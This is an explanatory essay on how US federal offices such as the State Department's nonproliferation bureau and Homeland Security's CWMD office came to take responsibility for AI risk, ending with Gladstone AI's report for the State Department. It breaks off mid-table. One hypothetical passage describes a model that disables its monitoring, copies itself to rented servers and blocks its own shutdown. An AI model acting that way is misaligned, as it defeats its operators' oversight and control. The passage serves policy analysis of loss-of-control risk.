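# How Government Offices Come to Be Responsible for AI Risk

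## How a new risk is assigned to a government office

In the United States, a federal office works on a danger because someone with the authority to assign the work has told it to. This instruction, called the office's mandate, may be a law from Congress, an order from the president or a document signed by a cabinet secretary. Without a mandate, officials who are worried about a danger seldom have the staff, money or standing to do anything about it.

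In 2021, no government office was obviously responsible for the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). That year Jeremie and Edouard Harris, two brothers who ran a small firm called Gladstone AI, began to brief federal officials on those risks. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* (March 2024) reports that many of the officials agreed the risks were significant but said another team or department was responsible. This account is the brothers' own recollection, but it is plausible. Each official may have been right that their own office was not responsible and wrong only in thinking that another one was, in which case no office was responsible.

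There were two tasks. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), the report that Gladstone later wrote for the State Department, separated two dangers. Weaponisation risk is the risk that people use AI to make or carry out attacks, for instance with chemical or biological weapons or through computer networks. Loss-of-control risk is the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and nobody can stop or correct it. Loss of control need not involve a human attacker or a familiar weapon, whereas weaponisation always involves the first and usually the second, and this difference greatly affects which office is responsible.

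### The instruments

A statute is the strongest way to make a task an office's job. Congress can use one to create the office, list its duties, give it power over private companies and set penalties for those who disobey. Passing a statute requires a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto, and repealing it requires the same. Congress can also write an end date into the law, so that the office lapses unless Congress renews it.

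A president can act alone, and faster, by executive order. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), an introduction from the Congressional Research Service, explains that an order has the force of law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated to him. So a president can tell the Commerce Department to study AI, or name one department to coordinate the rest, but he cannot make AI companies apply for licences unless an existing law gives him that power. The next president can also revoke the order for any reason, without anyone's approval. Richards gives the example of a requirement, introduced by George H. W. Bush in 1992, that federal contractors post a notice telling employees they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Congress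 can prevent such reversals by writing an order's terms into statute, as it did with several orders on Russian sanctions.

National security memoranda are a type of presidential directive. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows, concluded in *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) that a directive is as legally binding as an executive order. It also concluded that a directive stays in force after the president leaves office, until a successor acts. Presidents must publish most executive orders, but many security memoranda stay secret, so outsiders may never learn that an office has been given a certain job.

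Below the president, a secretary can reassign work within a department. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of State holds, with some exceptions, the authority that the law gives to any office in the department, and can delegate it. A short notice is enough to do this. In May 2021, the State Department's *Delegation of Management Authorities of the Secretary Of State* (2021) gave management functions to an under secretary "to the extent authorized by law". A secretary could assign responsibility for AI to a bureau in the same way, but could not give the bureau a power that the department lacks or bind another department. The same secretary or a successor could reverse the assignment by signing another notice.

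These instruments don't provide funding, which Congress appropriates through separate laws, usually for a year at a time. An office with duties but no appropriation can do little. Congress can also block an office it dislikes by forbidding the use of funds for it. Richards cites the case of a legal unit that Franklin Roosevelt ordered in 1943, for which Congress was still forbidding the use of funds in 2009.

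### Working across departments

Most dangers concern more than one department, so an office's mandate often covers its relations with other departments. Under an interagency mandate, an office must work on a problem with other departments or lead them on it. The department that coordinates the others is called the lead agency. It can call meetings, circulate drafts and raise objections, but it usually cannot give orders, because the other departments have their own secretaries, statutes and budgets. Some executive orders begin when an agency wants the whole executive branch to follow a policy and asks the president to require it, because the agency cannot bind the other departments itself.

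Joint decisions and disputes between departments go up through the committees of the National Security Council, which Congress created in 1947 to advise the president on security policy across departments. *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), a memorandum President Trump issued on his first day back in office, sets the current rules and revoked President Biden's equivalent memorandum of February 2021. If the State Department wants to act on a new AI system and the Treasury objects, the matter starts in a policy coordination committee, where officials at about the assistant secretary level work out the options under a chair from the council's staff. It then goes to the Deputies Committee, chaired by the principal deputy national security adviser, which checks that the analysis is fit for a decision. The next step is the Principals Committee, which is made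 up of cabinet members and chaired by the national security adviser. The principals can settle the matter if every voting member present agrees or abstains, and if they also agree that the president need not see it. One formal objection sends it to the full council, which the president chairs.

All of this helps once a question is on the agenda, but getting it there is harder. Voting members may propose items, though the chair decides whether to take them, and a new policy coordination committee needs approval from the national security adviser or the homeland security adviser. A danger that no department considers its responsibility has no natural sponsor. Membership also matters. The Secretary of Commerce, whose department houses the government's standards institute and its export-control bureau, is not on the White House's list of members and attends when the adviser invites him.

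The ladder predates the memorandum. *The Purge* (Curlee, 2026) traces it to Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the elder President Bush, and finds it in every administration since 1989, so the officials whom the Harrises met in 2021 worked under much the same arrangement. It is unclear how much of it still functions. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported a plan to cut the council's staff of 350 by about half. Curlee, whom the White House dismissed from that staff in April 2025, writes that fewer than fifty policy experts remained by June and that regular coordination at assistant-secretary level has never resumed.

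She has an obvious grievance, but the administration's officials defend the change more than they deny it. In *Trump administration places dozens of National Security Council officials on leave*, one of them described to the Washington Examiner a "complete reverse workflow" that starts from what the president wants. Others argued that the cabinet's members like each other, so there are no interagency quarrels to settle. That may be true. A system of this kind can act quickly on a danger that already interests the president, but it is a poor way to bring a new one to his attention.

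### Four things an office may have authority to do

An official who says that another department "has" an issue may be referring to any of several kinds of authority. Authority to study lets an office gather facts, hire advisers and write reports. Authority to coordinate lets it convene other departments and track what they do. Authority to test lets it run experiments on an AI model, but unless a law obliges the developer to hand the model over, the office depends on the developer's willingness to do so. Authority to compel lets it order a company to do something and punish a refusal, and must ultimately come from a statute.

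Harris and colleagues divided their proposals the same way. They asked the executive branch to set up an observatory to monitor advanced AI and an interagency task force to coordinate safeguards, both within one to three years. They also asked it for interim safeguards that would bind developers, which would have needed authority under an existing statute. They left it to Congress to create a permanent agency that could write rules and license AI development, on a timeline of four years or more.

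### Three theories of where a new task goes

James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agency heads want autonomy most, by which he meant a distinct job, few rivals and a staff that agrees on what the job is. He thought they therefore avoid tasks foreign to their core mission, even when those tasks come with more funding. This contradicts the common view that agencies take on as many responsibilities as they can. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, long kept the FBI out of narcotics work because he feared it would corrupt his agents.

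On this view, a weapons office will take up AI only to the extent that AI contributes to the weapon it is responsible for, and a standards laboratory will be willing to measure models but reluctant to police them. No office will seek responsibility for loss of control. Even weaponisation could at first seem to fall outside a weapons office's mission. Bajema (2024) recalls in *Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation* that many specialists in weapons of mass destruction argued until recently that AI, as a digital technology, would have little effect on the physical side of a weapons programme. An official who holds that belief and turns away a briefing on AI is applying his mission as he understands it, not shirking.

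John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is more about timing. In his account, problems, proposals and political moods develop separately until a crisis, an election or a deadline briefly opens a window for action. A policy entrepreneur, someone who has put time and reputation into a proposal, then attaches it to whatever problem or opportunity the window offers. If Kingdon is right, responsibility for AI will go to whichever office has an opening when a persistent person approaches it, which may not be the office best suited to it. Jeremie Harris's account sounds similar. He told GZERO Media, in *Avoiding extinction*, that his firm "happened upon" a team at the State Department about a year before the release of ChatGPT. A weakness of the theory is that windows are much easier to identify after someone has used them.

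The third idea comes from *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, by the law professors Freeman and Rossi (2012). They observe that lawmakers often give several agencies overlapping or fragmentary responsibilities for one problem. The average law delegates to almost three executive agencies, according to earlier research cited in *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*. Freeman and Rossi argue that merging agencies or abolishing functions will not solve the resulting problems, and they recommend duties to consult, formal agreements between agencies and joint policymaking.

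For AI, this theory predicts that several offices will share responsibility, even if people propose a single agency, and that results will depend on how well their parts of the work fit together. But the theory starts from tasks that Congress has already assigned, so it explains much less about a task that Congress has given to no one.

### One model, two findings

Suppose that in 2021 a company's engineers discover that their new model gives useful help with making a chemical weapon, and they call the federal government. In a second hypothetical case, the model gives no such help, but the engineers call because during a trial it switches off its monitoring software, copies itself to rented servers and prevents them from shutting it down.

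| Department | Claim if the model helps with a chemical weapon | Claim if the model evades its operators |
|---|---|---|
| State | Duties under the treaty that bans chemical weapons; a mandate to stop their spread | None under the treaty; perhaps something under "emerging technologies" |
| Commerce | Export controls; rules for chemical firms under the same treaty | A voluntary framework on AI risk, which Congress had just told its standards institute to write |
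| Homeland Security | A statutory office for countering weapons of mass destruction; security rules for chemical plants | Help for the owners of affected networks |
| Justice | A criminal law against making a chemical weapon or knowingly helping someone else to | Computer-crime law, if prosecutors can find a culpable person |
| Defense | Protection of troops against chemical attack | Rules on autonomy, for its own weapons only |
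| Intelligence agencies | A centre that follows the spread of such weapons | None, unless a foreign state is involved |

Many offices could take the first call, including two in the State Department alone. Its Office of Chemical and Biological Weapons Affairs serves as the national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to a Future of Life Institute profile of the department's arms-control bureau. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation had teams with an interagency mandate that covered chemical weapons, TIME reported. This is what Freeman and Rossi describe as shared regulatory space, and the likely failure is that the departments get in one another's way or each wait for the others to act. All these claims to responsibility concern the weapon, and none gave a department clear power to order the company to keep the model off the market.

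Most of the offices' claims to responsibility don't apply to the second call, because it doesn't involve a toxic chemical. A law that took effect in January 2021 required the standards institute to write its framework and created a White House office to coordinate federal work on AI. These provisions gave authority to study and coordinate, but no power to demand the model for testing or to order anyone to switch it off. Only the State Department's claim could be stretched to cover this call. TIME describes the mandate of the department's nonproliferation bureau as covering risks from emerging technologies, and an AI system that nobody can stop is surely one of those risks. But the bureau did not yet count AI among the risks it monitored, and in October 2022 it sought bids for a report to help it decide whether it should.

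An escaped model will probably do some particular damage sooner or later, such as breaking into a bank or a power company, and the office for that industry will then step in. But that office, the first with a firm claim to the problem, would arrive only after the damage. Its mandate would be to deal with the break-in, for example by restoring the bank's systems. It would still be no department's job to find out why the model escaped its operators and whether the company's next model will do the same.

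## Weapons offices and the first emerging-technology offices, 1997 to 2022

Two of the federal weapons offices with a claim to the chemical-weapon call later also took up AI: the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation (ISN) and Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD). Both were formed by mergers and ended in the reorganisations of 2025 and 2026. They dealt mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and the people who wrote their mandates had treaties, smugglers and terrorists in mind.

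### Arms control moves into the State Department

The United States had an independent Arms Control and Disarmament Agency until 1999. According to Golan-Vilella, in *State Dept. Restructures Arms Control Bureaus*, Senator Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, demanded that the agency be dissolved in exchange for letting the Senate vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Clinton administration agreed and merged the agency into the State Department.

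The merger created a new under secretary for arms control and international security, who oversaw several bureaus. The Arms Control Association's *State Department Reorganization Approved* describes how three of them divided most of the work on dangerous weapons. The arms control bureau negotiated and carried out agreements to limit existing stockpiles. The nonproliferation bureau tried to keep weapons away from states and groups that had none. The verification bureau, which Congress had created, judged whether other countries were complying with their commitments.

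The under secretary also had a role outside the department. According to the State Department's public description, *Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security*, the office "leads the interagency policy process on nonproliferation". It probably had the usual powers of a lead agency, so it could convene the other departments and draft a common position but not overrule them. Commerce still enforced export controls, for example, and Defense still commanded its forces.

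The under secretary's lead role covered only nonproliferation. To convene the departments on AI, an under secretary would first have had to persuade them that AI helped weapons to spread. That argument is reasonable for weaponisation risk but would have been weak for loss-of-control risk.

### The merger that made ISN

In 2003 and early 2004, the State Department often could not lead other departments because its officials did not agree on who spoke for it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Reorganization Run Amok*, as many as four officials, one from each of the three bureaus and one from the under secretary's office, sometimes tried to represent the department at the same interagency meeting. At a 2004 conference to prepare for a review of the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, three assistant secretaries, an under secretary and an ambassador all delivered American statements,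 two of which repeated each other.

The department's inspector general reviewed the three bureaus that spring and summer. He concluded that the arms control bureau had too little work, the nonproliferation bureau had too much, and all three duplicated one another's work. He recommended merging the first two and narrowing the role of the verification bureau.

*Reorganization Run Amok* disputes the diagnosis. It says the trouble came from John Bolton, then the under secretary, who distrusted the nonproliferation bureau because it sometimes disagreed with him and who encouraged the other two bureaus to intrude on its work. If so, a clear instruction from above would have been enough to stop it. Other officials told the Arms Control Association that ideology played no part, and that treaties were a poor defence against terrorists and governments that break their word. The essay takes the career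 staff's side throughout, but it is right that three bureaus with the same boss can fight over responsibilities for more than a year only if the boss allows it.

Condoleezza Rice announced the merger in July 2005. Congress had fifteen days to review the plan, and some members placed holds on it. Boese explains in *State Department Announces Reorganization* that a hold has no legal force, but the executive branch usually respects one because Congress controls its funding. The chairman of the House committee lifted his hold after getting more information, but Joe Biden, then the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, kept his in place. The department established ISN anyway on 13 September 2005.

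It did so in a hurry. On the first day, three of ISN's new offices had no employees, and the department had not yet assigned anyone from the old bureaus to the new one. The verification bureau, which the inspector general had wanted to shrink, grew in the reorganisation. It was the only one of the three bureaus with its own statute, and it fared better than the other two. Some officials had argued that, because of the statute, only Congress could cut it back. *Reorganization Run Amok* calls this argument a red herring, because the department's leaders could have clarified the lines of authority without changing the statute.

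The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined whether the merger had met its goals. The department had wanted to concentrate on the threats that followed the attacks of September 2001, to reduce inefficiency and top-heavy management, and to end the overlap between bureaus. In GAO's *State Department* (2009), the auditors compared the bureaus before and after:

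| | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaus | 3 | 2 |
| Offices and functions | 30 | 26 |
| Senior executives | 27 | 20 |
| All higher-ranking employees | 91 | 100 |
| Executive office staff | 44 | 50 |

The department had fewer bureaus and fewer senior executives, but more high-ranking staff overall. Some offices were still overworked and others underworked, and complaints about overlap continued. GAO concluded that the department could not show whether it had achieved all its objectives, because it had neither defined them clearly nor chosen a way to measure them. GAO also checked the department against eight practices that it associates with successful mergers, and found that the department had generally followed one, partly followed two and neglected the other five. GAO wrote that the reorganisation "appeared to lose credibility among staff" (quoted in The Foreign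 Service Journal, 2009).

One of GAO's complaints was that the Foreign Affairs Manual, where the State Department records what each bureau is for, did not define the responsibilities of the two new bureaus in 2009. The inspector general had noted the same omission for the three old bureaus in 2004. The department added ISN's role in April 2011, more than five years after the bureau opened, so until then officials could not use the manual to check whether a new danger belonged to ISN.

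John Wolf, who had run the nonproliferation bureau until 2004, thought all this mattered less than leadership. "It's not really a question of where the deck chairs are," he told reporters, according to Boese. He may well be right about dangers the department already works on, because a determined leader can make up for a bad organisation chart. The chart matters more for a new danger, because its advocates rely on it to find the right office before any leader takes an interest.

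### The 2010 reshuffle

Hillary Clinton's State Department reorganized again in October 2010, renaming the verification bureau the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance and transferring several of ISN's offices to it. Golan-Vilella reports that the change affected fewer than 35 of roughly 325 employees. The department argued that negotiators would write better agreements if they worked beside the people who check compliance. Senator Richard Lugar, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, objected that the people who negotiate a treaty should not also verify it, but Congress did not act during the review period.

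The reorganization split responsibility for chemical and biological weapons, the weapons AI researchers would later worry about most. The arms control bureau took the lead on the Chemical Weapons Convention, while ISN kept the Biological Weapons Convention. An AI developer whose model helped with both a nerve agent and a pathogen would have had to contact both bureaus to reach the officials in charge of the treaties.

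ISN also remained responsible for preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction, the missiles that deliver them, and "the materials, equipment, and technology needed to build them". Whether this covered AI depends on how strictly one reads "needed". A strict reading excludes language models, because people built chemical weapons for a century without them. A looser reading would include them, because they could make the work easier. The department's description also included "other destabilizing conventional military capabilities", which might cover an AI weapon in a foreign army. It did not obviously cover an AI system that escapes from the company that made it.

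### Homeland Security's office

Homeland Security's line of offices began with an effort to stop nuclear smuggling. Several departments already ran programmes against it, but observers had long considered these poorly coordinated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Global Nuclear Detection Architecture*. In April 2005 George W. Bush ordered the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up a Domestic Nuclear Detection Office.

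Bush's order, the White House's *Domestic Nuclear Detection* (2005), is a good example of an interagency mandate. It made the new office the "primary entity in the United States Government" for developing a domestic system to detect nuclear and radiological material. It told the departments of State, Defense, Energy and Justice to supply experts, and it required a report to the president within 120 days and at least once a year after that. It also protected the existing powers of almost every other department. Energy kept all its authorities and the lead on nonproliferation research, and Defense kept its chain of command. State, Defense and Energy continued to run detection outside the United States. The office therefore had a clear mission and could call on other departments' experts, but it did not control what those departments did.

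Congress wrote the office into law in 2006. The office bought radiation detectors for border officers and the Coast Guard, paid for detection equipment in large cities, and helped coordinate the tracing of nuclear material to its source. A separate Office of Health Affairs dealt with biological and chemical threats.

In 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting secretary of homeland security, decided to bring these functions together. According to *Statement of Rep. Dan Donovan*, she used a power Congress had already given the secretary to reorganise the department, so she only needed to notify Congress. CWMD opened that December. The Department of Homeland Security (2017) told a House subcommittee that the aim was "elevating and streamlining" its role against weapons of mass destruction.

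A year later, the U.S. Congress' *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Act of 2018* (2018) gave CWMD a basis in law, abolished the two older offices, and made CWMD's head the secretary's principal adviser on weapons of mass destruction. CWMD's mission was to coordinate with other federal efforts and to write the department's strategy and policy for detecting and protecting against "unauthorized chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear materials, devices, or agents". The mission covered the development of such weapons as well as their use. This would later matter for AI, because a language model is most likely to help while someone is still working out how to make the weapon.

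Congress limited the office in two ways. First, the law said that the authority of CWMD's head "shall not affect or diminish the authority or the responsibility of any officer" in the rest of the department, or in any other agency, over their own functions, staff and money. So CWMD could write a strategy for the department but could not order the border agency or the Coast Guard to follow it. Second, CWMD could ask other departments to lend it experts but had to reimburse them.

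An office like CWMD depends on the cooperation of the agencies it serves, even for a concrete task such as replacing the radiation monitors at American ports. CWMD managed the purchase, but Customs and Border Protection operated the machines. GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022) describes complaints from customs officials that the replacements, which were running late, raised more false alarms over harmless goods than planned. GAO advised CWMD to consult its customers again and reconsider the purchase.

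The second limit was that the office would close five years after the act became law, in December 2023, unless Congress extended it. Ten days before that deadline, a supporter in the House was still arguing for an extension (Congressional Record, 2023). An end date forces Congress to consider whether an office is worth keeping, but it also makes it harder to recruit specialists and to plan research that may outlast the office.

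CWMD had low staff morale. In 2019 it came last among federal component offices in a ranking of the best places to work, and GAO reports that it had risen only to 403rd out of 411 by 2020. Homeland Security had accepted GAO's advice on how to run a merger, which the State Department had largely neglected in 2005. Homeland Security asked employees for their views and appointed a team to lead the consolidation. CWMD's low ranking suggests that good practice in a merger is not enough to make the merged office work well.

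Gary Rasicot, who had been CWMD's acting head for more than two years in all, asked the Senate to renew the office in July 2022. In *Addressing Weapons of Mass Destruction and Health Security Threats to the Homeland*, Rasicot (2022) said machine learning and AI could improve the detection of CBRN threats. He also warned that risks were changing as technologies converged and more people gained access to information with both peaceful and military uses. That warning would cover a chatbot that explains how to culture a pathogen. But the office then worked mostly on detectors, training and disease surveillance, and it would have needed different expertise to assess the information a language model could provide.

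### AI in a mission statement

By December 2020, the State Department's *Office of Emerging Security Challenges* already listed "the national security implications of artificial intelligence" as part of the office's work, along with missile defence cooperation, space security, the polar regions and stability in cyberspace. The office belonged to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, the former verification bureau.

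The list suggests that the office would have started with how armies use AI. Governments negotiate with one another over space, missile defence and the Arctic, and in cyberspace the office developed confidence-building measures, which are steps that rival states take to reassure each other. The office would have been a less obvious place to report that an American company's product could help a terrorist.

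An official who told the Harris brothers in 2021 that someone else was responsible for AI could have meant this office, but ISN sought bids for a report on AI in 2022. Kingdon's theory of policy windows explains why ISN did so better than the mission statements do.

### The bureau that stalled

In June 2019 the department notified Congress that it planned to create a larger office, the Bureau of Cyberspace Security and Emerging Technologies, which would absorb the Office of Emerging Security Challenges and the department's cyber coordinator. The bureau would have 80 full-time staff and a projected budget of $20.8 million, about a twentieth of what CWMD received in 2021.

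Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary who ran ISN, explained the emerging-technology half of the plan in October 2020. He said the department needed full-time specialists in AI and machine learning, quantum information, nanotechnology, biology, hypersonic systems, outer space, additive manufacturing and directed energy (Bugos 2021, *State Reviews Plans for New Tech Bureau*). With these eight fields and cyberspace diplomacy to cover, the bureau could have spared only a small team for AI.

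Few people disputed that the department needed a new office, but there was disagreement over what it should cover and who should oversee it. A bill in the House, the Cyber Diplomacy Act of 2019, would have put cybersecurity, the digital economy and internet freedom in one office. The department wanted its bureau to handle only security, under the under secretary for arms control, and to leave the rest where it was. Two advisory commissions also disagreed about oversight. In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission recommended placing the bureau under the under secretary for political affairs or someone more senior. In July the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, preferred the under secretary for arms control.

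The choice of under secretary would have shaped what the bureau did about AI. If the bureau had reported to the under secretary for arms control, it would have treated AI mainly as a matter of weapons and rival powers. If it had reported to the under secretary for political affairs, AI would have competed for attention with the rest of American diplomacy, but the bureau might have found it easier to deal with companies, trade and civil liberties too.

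Eliot Engel, the Democratic chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, placed a hold on the plan in June 2019. He argued that it focused too narrowly on security and neglected economic interests and internet freedom. The department had created ISN in 2005 despite a senator's hold, but this time it waited a year and a half.

During the wait, Engel and the committee's senior Republican, Michael McCaul, asked GAO to review the plan. For *Cyber Diplomacy* (2020), published that September, GAO interviewed officials at six departments that work with the State Department on cyberspace: Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury. Officials from all six said that State had not involved them and that they had not known about the plan. GAO warned that the new bureau could duplicate other agencies' work and recommended that State consult them.

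The State Department refused, replying that the bureau was an internal matter, that other agencies were not stakeholders in it, and that none of them, as far as it knew, had consulted the State Department before reorganising their own cyber offices. The last point is a strange defence, because if it is true, seven departments were arranging their work on a shared problem without telling one another, which is close to what GAO was worried about. GAO accepted that the department had no legal duty to consult, but Freeman and Rossi's remedy for shared responsibilities would have imposed one.

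GAO's second objection was about the evidence behind the department's design. When auditors asked for it, officials produced briefing slides and a memo from June 2018. The slides listed the advantages and drawbacks of four possible places for the bureau. One drawback of the option closest to the eventual plan was that splitting cyber policy between two under secretaries could make it harder to coordinate and to agree on common positions. GAO's *Cyber Diplomacy* (2021) notes that neither the memo nor the notice to Congress explained how the department would deal with this problem. The auditors also found no analysis to support the staff and money the department had requested.

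The department answered that its cyber coordinator had reported informally to the under secretary for arms control since mid-2018 without any such difficulty. This was some evidence, and more than the department had offered before, but GAO could not check it because the department did not put the auditors in touch with the other bureaus. GAO was also asking for proof that is hard to supply, since a department can only argue about how an office that does not exist yet would work.

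Secretary of State Mike Pompeo approved the bureau on 7 January 2021, less than two weeks before the administration left office. Three weeks later, the department had not created it. His successor, Antony Blinken, supported the general idea but ordered a review of the bureau's mission, scope and place in the department.

The review led the department to open a different bureau, the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, in April 2022. The department first consulted Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce, the FBI and two White House offices. GAO closed its recommendation on consultation as fulfilled, and later closed its recommendation on evidence as fulfilled too. The new bureau's name did not include "emerging technologies", and the department later appointed a separate special envoy for critical and emerging technology.

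The bureau opened almost three years after the first notice to Congress, although the department had treated its subject as a diplomatic priority since 2011. The Harrises began their briefings in the middle of that delay. A State Department official looking for the right colleague to refer them to in 2021 would have found one small office with AI in its mission, and the department had planned to fold that office into a bureau that was under review.

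## The briefings that led the State Department to commission an AI report, 2021 to 2024

Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded an AI company in 2016 and later sold it, Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media. He told VentureBeat that they first became uneasy in 2019, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-2. Its successor, GPT-3, convinced them in 2020 that larger models would keep getting more capable and that the industry was already far along that path. They checked this impression with researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and other companies. They then left their company and spent about a year studying AI safety and briefing senior defence and security officials in the United States, Canada and Britain.

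### The search for an office

The brothers briefed everyone from cabinet secretaries to working-level staff. By late 2021 they were also teaching courses for senior American security officials on language models and the risks of weaponisation and loss of control. Jeremie Harris remembers that these officials were receptive and understood how AI might come to pose dangers on the scale of weapons of mass destruction, but did not know what to do about it. This fits the brothers' story of officials who agreed with them and then named another team as responsible, since people who don't know how to deal with a problem can easily conclude that it belongs to somebody else.

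The story of this search comes from the founders, who told it to TIME and GZERO. Neither outlet named the officials who sent them elsewhere or the departments those officials had in mind. The briefings themselves have some outside support. In a press release that Gladstone AI later issued, Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, said the firm had briefed that department's leaders on advanced AI well before the release of ChatGPT. Bunnell was helping to promote the firm, and he did not describe how his colleagues responded. If he is right, the department that housed CWMD had heard the warning early, but the State Department was the one that paid for a study.

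The brothers set up Gladstone with Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department. VentureBeat dates the firm to 2022, but HigherGov's *Gladstone Ai Usa*, a page in a federal contractor database, gives a founding date of 7 October 2021 and a federal registration eight days later. GZERO also gives 2021, so that year is probably right. The firm was therefore less than three months old when it found the interested team in ISN in late 2021.

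According to Jeremie Harris, that team already understood why it mattered that AI was advancing through larger and more powerful models. Harris and Beall gave the bureau further briefings. In October 2022, the bureau invited bids for a report to inform a decision on whether to add AI to the risks it monitored.

The Harrises fit Kingdon's description of policy entrepreneurs well. They had left a business to work on the problem, and they kept going after repeated referrals. The policy window Kingdon describes is harder to identify, because no crisis, election or deadline seems to have pushed ISN to act. The brothers found one team that was willing to listen and had money for a study. Wilson's theory also fits, because a bureau that commissions a report can look into an unfamiliar task without accepting it.

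### The contract

Sources disagree on when the department commissioned the report. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat it was in October 2022, and a text quoted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI* gives the same month. GZERO's introduction to its interview and TIME both give November, and TIME cites public records for the date and for the contract's value of $250,000. The most likely explanation is that the department issued the tender in October and awarded the contract in November.

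The contractor database HigherGov dates Gladstone's most recent federal award to 11 January 2023, but does not show whether this was the State Department's contract. A January award would fit the firm's statement that it developed the plan over thirteen months, since it delivered the plan on 26 February 2024. Whatever the date of the award, the tender came before the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so ISN was not reacting to the public alarm that followed.

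Harris and colleagues cite an earlier document produced under the contract, a 2023 survey of AI technologies and where research was heading. For the action plan, they spoke with more than two hundred people in the American, British and Canadian governments and at large cloud providers, AI safety organisations and the companies building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Some of their contacts at those companies were informal.

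Jeremie Harris told GZERO that the firm also held workshops where weapons experts from across the government discussed AI and challenged the report's analysis and recommendations. The State Department's sponsorship presumably made the workshops easier to arrange. The experts could judge whether a claim about biological attacks was realistic, but they had no comparable experience with AI systems that resist their operators.

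The firm chose its interviewees partly from people it already knew, which was probably the only practical way for a four-person company to reach staff at secretive laboratories. Harris said it had also sought out sceptics. This method is useful for finding out what insiders worry about, but it is a poor way to measure how many of them share a worry.

Gladstone published the finished 247-page plan on 11 March 2024. Its first page carries a disclaimer that the contents are the authors' responsibility and do not reflect the views of the department or the government. Egan reports in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* that a State Department official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the report and repeated the disclaimer. A White House spokesperson responded by pointing to President Biden's executive order on AI and urging Congress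 to pass bipartisan legislation. The State Department did not respond when TIME asked whether ISN had decided to add AI to its list.

### AI as a proliferation problem

ISN's interest made sense because nonproliferation is mainly about limiting access to technology. The Washington think tank CNAS (2022) distinguishes it from other kinds of arms control. A ban on landmines lets countries have the underlying technology but forbids them to develop, produce or stockpile the weapon. An arms-limitation treaty permits the weapon but caps the number. A nonproliferation regime, such as the one built on the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, is meant to stop more countries from getting the technology.

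Harris and colleagues used terms a weapons bureau would recognise, writing that advanced AI was creating "WMD-like" and "WMD-enabling" risks (WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction). "WMD-enabling" fits ISN's existing work, because the bureau already worries about weapons such as nerve agents, which a model could help someone make. "WMD-like" goes further by treating AI as a danger in its own right, because it could do as much damage even if no chemical, pathogen or bomb is involved. Weaponisation risk can enter ISN's mandate under either term, but loss-of-control risk can enter only under "WMD-like".

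The comparison with weapons material works best for computer chips. Developers need large numbers of specialised chips to train a frontier model, much as a country needs enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb. Governments can count chips, license their export and track where they go. TIME reports that Gladstone thought control of this hardware might be the most important safeguard. It suggested that the government explore making export licences conditional on built-in technology that would reveal whether the chips were being used for a large training run.

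They also borrowed the idea of breakout time from nuclear policy. It is how long a country would need to produce enough material for one bomb, and diplomats try to make it long enough for others to notice and respond. Harris and colleagues defined an AI breakout timeline as the time someone would need to train a model from scratch that matched the best existing one. In their example, regulators set limits so that matching GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would take at least 18 months under worst-case assumptions.

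The comparison is weaker for the finished model. Someone who steals uranium gets a fixed amount of it, and the owner can notice that it is missing. An AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, are a computer file. A thief can copy the file without removing it and give it to any number of people, who need far less hardware to run the model than its developer needed to train it. If a developer publishes the weights, nobody has to steal them, and Edouard Harris told VentureBeat that users could cheaply retrain such a model for attacks and that its developer could not take it back.

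Breakout times also depend on how much computing power is needed, which keeps falling as researchers find ways to get the same performance from less, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little. The Gladstone report conceded that this trend might eventually make it impractical to control AI through hardware. It suggested that a federal agency could block publication of research that makes training more efficient, but acknowledged that this might harm American industry and prove unworkable. Readers who commented on Mowshowitz (2024), *On the Gladstone Report*, added that a legal limit on computing power would give researchers a strong reason to look for such savings. A regulator could respond by lowering the limit, but each cut would affect more companies.

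Most of ISN's work concerned foreign governments, smugglers and terrorists, but the companies that alarmed the Harrises were mainly American. The State Department had little authority over these companies and could not tell OpenAI, for example, how to train a model, though it could negotiate with allies about chips.

Loss of control fits the comparison worst. Nonproliferation assumes that the present holders can keep the material safe and that the danger starts when somebody else gets it. But an AI system may escape its operators inside the company that built it, before anyone steals or sells it. Harris and colleagues argued that the spread of AI capabilities makes both risks worse, which is reasonable, since more developers means more chances for one to lose control. Even a perfect nonproliferation policy, however, would not prevent the first developer from losing control of its own system.

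### What the report proposed

ISN had wanted help with a fairly narrow decision, whether to monitor AI. The report laid out a much broader plan for the whole government, Congress and other countries, with three new domestic bodies and two international ones.

| Proposed body | What it would do | Who would create it |
|---|---|---|
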